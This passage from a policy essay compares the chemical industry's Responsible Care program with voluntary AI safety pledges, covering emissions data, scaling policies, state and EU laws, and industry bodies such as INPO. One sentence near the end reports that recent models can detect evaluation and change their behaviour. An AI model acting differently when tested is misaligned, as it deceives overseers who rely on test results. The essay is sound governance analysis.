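| Nitrogen oxide emissions intensity | -15% |
| Greenhouse gas intensity | -14% |
| Hazardous air pollutants | -6% |
| Energy intensity | -5% |

In July 2026 the American Chemistry Council also announced a third consecutive year of record employee safety.

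Four of the five environmental figures are intensities, meaning emissions or energy relative to output, so the totals could rise if production grew fast enough. The fifth, for hazardous air pollutants, now shows a decrease, but the 2024 edition of the same sheet showed a 2% increase since 2017 and a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting them. A note to *Protecting the Environment*, the association's page on emissions, mentions changes in the scope and collection of the data. Some of the improvement between editions may be real, but a reader cannot tell how much.

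The larger problem is that none of these figures compares members with other chemical companies. Sixteen years after the program's launch, the trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry reported a similar claim by the association, that Responsible Care had helped cut emissions by 70%. Yet the December 2013 draft on certification implies that emissions fell by about 56% between 1996 and 2010 for reasons common to members and non-members, so a non-member could have claimed much the same progress without joining. The association also said that its workers' safety record was four times better than the average for US manufacturing, but that average includes businesses as different from chemical plants as sawmills and foundries.

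Figures like these are still useful for tracking members as a group, and they would make a serious deterioration harder to hide. Measuring the program's effect also requires data on non-members, much of which the TRI already supplies for emissions, and exact records of which companies belonged in which years. Li and colleagues repeatedly called and emailed the association to ask for those membership records, but it refused.

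## How AI governance writers use the case, and how far the comparison holds

Few writers on AI governance discuss Responsible Care at any length. Critics of AI pledges more often compare them with the early internet and social media, as Mozilla's Linda Griffin (2023) did in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*. Moritz von Knebel's *Case Study* is the fullest account of Responsible Care written with AI in mind. It is part of a collection on standards organised by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

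Von Knebel quotes King and Lenox's finding that members improved more slowly than nonmembers and the later estimate that membership raised pollution by 15.9%. He adds in a footnote that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. He still sees good reason to think the program made the industry safer overall, if only indirectly, because large companies taught smaller ones how to control emissions and managers came to see their responsibilities more broadly. He concludes that early AI standards may be worth having even if they prove too weak, because the industry can tighten them later. He also warns that weak standards can create a false sense of security.

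Some of his account needs correcting. He leaves out that King and Lenox called their own evidence of slower improvement weak, and that an earlier version of the 15.9% study put the effect near zero. Both studies measured pollution, but he offers them as signs that the program may have made safety worse. He omits the accident study, which suggested the opposite. He also credits the program with bringing "a large majority of companies onboard", but King and Lenox counted only 130 member firms out of about 1,500 in 1990. The association's members make 85–90% of US chemicals by volume.

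Von Knebel's best evidence for the hopeful lesson is the Security Code, which the association added after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Companies sorted their sites into four tiers by risk, assessed how vulnerable each one was, made improvements and had an outsider verify them. A later federal program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, used similar tiers and assessments but relied on government inspectors. The voluntary code seems to have shaped the law, although Congress let the program's authority lapse in July 2023. It is unclear whether the code made plants safer. The association told the Senate that members had spent more than $17 billion on security under the code, but von Knebel points out that no group of members went without it, so there is nothing to compare them with.

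Two other papers cite King and Lenox for a single point each. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the study in a footnote to illustrate the difficulties of self-regulation, which is fair. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) cites it, among other works, for the advice that certifiers should assess companies continuously, "rather than only once or not at all". King and Lenox studied a program with no compulsory outside assessment and did not compare different schedules, so their results bear only on whether companies should be assessed at all.

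Cihon and colleagues also distinguish two ways a certificate can fail. It can be inaccurate because the company does not meet the criteria, or accurate but useless because meeting the criteria does not produce the intended result. Responsible Care's self-graded forms in the 1990s made the first problem more likely, and its audits after 2005 may have had the second.

The more optimistic claim that Responsible Care worked once it had outside verification appears to come from King's own article for the Tuck School, but the later studies of certification do not support it.

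### The case that pledges fail without sanctions

Many AI companies have published what Anthropic calls a responsible scaling policy. It sets out which safeguards the company will add as its models become more dangerous, and sometimes when it would stop. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* objects that companies can violate these policies without serious repercussions.

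*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), a game-theory paper, makes this objection more precise by modeling a race in which developers can act safely or cut corners. In the model, punishing everyone who takes risks can do harm, because some risk-taking is good for society. Outcomes are better when developers can choose to pledge safe conduct and their peers or an institution punish only those who break the pledge. Responsible Care in the 1990s had a pledge but did not punish companies that broke it.

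The record of AI pledges gives the objection some support. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero.

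A company could score zero without breaking its word, because only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the companies also mostly do not develop their own models. A high score does not show that the pledge changed anything, since a company might have tested its models anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' joint safety body, got the six highest scores. The Forum may help, but its members also all signed in the first round and include the largest developers. Studies of Responsible Care had the same self-selection problem.

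Anthropic's 2026 policy revision is better evidence. The company gave up a guarantee about the safety of new model releases, according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. The company said that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* explains the reasoning: if a careful company pauses alone, less careful rivals set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

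The newsletter takes that argument seriously but concludes that it shows why voluntary commitments cannot be the final authority. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* likewise blames a failure of coordination rather than a lack of goodwill, and calls for a body with the power to block a release. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, criticizes the procedure because no outside body could object when Anthropic revised the same policy in May 2025.

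Gunningham thought chemical companies were held back by doubts about other firms' efforts, and Anthropic's explanation is similar. But a chemical company that installed a scrubber on its own still gave its neighbours cleaner air, whereas Anthropic claims that stopping on its own could leave the world less safe. If that is right, a promise to pause is harder to keep than any Responsible Care commitment. The claim is also convenient for a company that wants to continue, and outsiders have no good way to test it.

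In fairness to Anthropic, people noticed its retreat because the original promise was specific, while the chemical association never set an emission limit that it could later withdraw.

Responsible Care's record on pollution is consistent with the view that pledges fail without sanctions, but it cannot show that sanctions would have fixed the problem. Emissions did not discernibly improve after the association added audits and a threat of expulsion. There is no documented case of the association carrying out that threat, so the program was not a real test of penalties.

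### Pledges as a first stage

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford defends pledges as a normal stage on the way to law. Pledges may matter in court even before a legislature acts. Someone suing for negligence has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, and the industry's promises can help establish what is reasonable. The Canadian chemical companies' lawyers worried about this in 1983. But courts act after the harm, and Thomas adds that a company facing claims from a catastrophe might be unable to pay them.

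*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) took the middle position that self-regulation would not be enough on its own but would often serve as a foundation for other rules. That has largely happened. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the leading AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the EU's code of practice places similar obligations on companies that sign it, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. This is stronger evidence than anything in the chemical case that voluntary commitments can be a first stage of regulation, because the laws require companies to follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves.

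Companies can therefore now be penalized for breaking some AI promises. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's penalties are the largest. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The White House commitments still have no stated penalty.

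The American laws mostly hold a company to a framework it wrote itself, and the company can write a weaker one. Responsible Care had the same gap, because the association's auditors checked companies against targets the companies had chosen. The EU's penalties are for breaking the AI Act, so they depend less on what a company has promised, but nobody yet knows how the Commission will use them.

### An industry body with a regulator behind it

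The usual counterexample to Responsible Care is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Askell and colleagues mention it in the same footnote, as the more successful of the two programs. US nuclear operators set it up in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and rate each plant, and the operators' chief executives learn how their plants compare.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats INPO as unusually effective self-regulation and points to the regulator and insurer behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can take away a plant's licence, and the operators insure one another through a mutual company, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. Chemical plants had government regulators too, but they did not enforce the Responsible Care codes. Responsible Care members even had fewer planned workplace safety inspections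 than other firms. So a regulator strengthens self-regulation only if it gives firms more to lose by performing poorly in the industry's own program.

INPO's success is harder to measure than its reputation suggests. Every US nuclear operator belongs, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The industry's safety record improved after 1979, but government rules became stricter too. Nuclear operators also had less to lose by cooperating than AI companies do. In INPO's early years, most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, while AI companies compete for the same customers and investors.

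Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation, and turn them into recommendations for industry bodies and regulators. They chose two industries where such bodies had been key to improving safety, so the cases can show how success comes about but not how often. Responsible Care is the obvious case to compare with them.

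Thomas proposes going further than INPO, with a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices more than 3,000 US securities brokers. Congress would require the leading AI companies to join. The Frontier Model Forum would write and enforce the rules, and could suspend a model or fine its developer. A new government agency could overrule the Forum. The law would also protect members from antitrust suits, which the chemical association had reason to fear.

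This would give the industry body most of what the chemical association lacked in the 1990s. Thomas accepts that there is a real risk that a dozen powerful companies could dominate it, and proposes independent directors and protection for whistleblowers. Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, also favour combining industry rules with government oversight, but they cite complaints that FINRA lacks transparency and due process.

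### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The AI industry shares the problem that Responsible Care was meant to solve. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry, just as Union Carbide's disaster hurt every chemical company. There are only about a dozen leading AI developers, so each can watch the others more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could, and each has more to lose from a shared disgrace. But a single holdout also matters more. An AI company that skimps on testing may hope to gain a lead that its rivals cannot close, whereas a chemical company that skimped on pollution control saved some money.

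The small number also makes AI pledges much harder to study. King and Lenox studied thousands of plants, most of them outside the program. Nearly all the leading AI developers have made some kind of safety pledge, so there is hardly anyone to compare them with. Comparing early and late signers of the White House commitments would reveal little, because the second of the three rounds included Adobe, Nvidia and Palantir, whose businesses are too unlike OpenAI's.

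AI also has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, to which both members and non-members had to report by law. Wang and colleagues had to rely on whatever AI companies chose to publish. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, which chemical plants cannot do, so even a compulsory public record of test results could mislead.

Outside auditors could help, but the chemical industry's experience suggests they would not be enough. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates three methods of verifying AI companies' conduct as unworkable under pure self-regulation, because each needs a trusted outsider to vouch for the result. It allows that an industry with independent auditors might do better, but the chemical industry set up such auditors and did not do discernibly better on emissions.

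The biggest difference is in the kind of harm. The strongest findings about Responsible Care concern routine emissions, which companies can reduce gradually. The AI harms that most worry safety advocates are rare and severe, more like Bhopal. The studies of chemical accidents are therefore the most relevant evidence, but they are also the least reliable because serious accidents are rare even at chemical plants.

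With a dozen AI companies the problem would be far worse. Suppose that ten companies go three years without a catastrophe, which makes 30 company-years. If the risk is constant and independent from year to year, the highest yearly risk per company that is still consistent with that record, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

or nearly 10%. Three good years would tell us almost nothing about whether the pledges were working. Near misses are more common and could provide more data. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) urges AI organisations to expect them and learn from them, and argues that self-regulation needs incentives that protect people who raise concerns and make it costly to ignore a documented hazard. Waiting for more serious evidence has been the usual course. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that many industries accepted rigorous outside oversight only after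 disasters, such as the 1937 drug poisoning that killed more than 100 Americans. The chemical industry took two decades after Bhopal to make audits compulsory.

The AI pledges most resemble Responsible Care in what companies promise. Most of the White House commitments, like most of the Responsible Care codes, concern procedures. A company can test its models for dangerous abilities, share information and fund safety research, and still release a dangerous model. To promise results, companies would need a measure of danger they could agree on.

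Such a measure would be hard to find. Suppose, for example, that AI companies agreed to limit how capable their models may become, and judged capability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum.

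Companies could get around such a limit with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at a task such as writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

King and Lenox faced a simpler version of this problem with pounds of emissions, and a regulator had already set the thresholds they used to weight chemicals by toxicity. Perplexity gives every word equal weight, and there is no agreed set of weights for dangerous abilities. For perplexity figures to serve the same purpose as the Toxics Release Inventory, every leading developer would also have to report them, and someone outside the companies would have to choose the text on which perplexity is measured.
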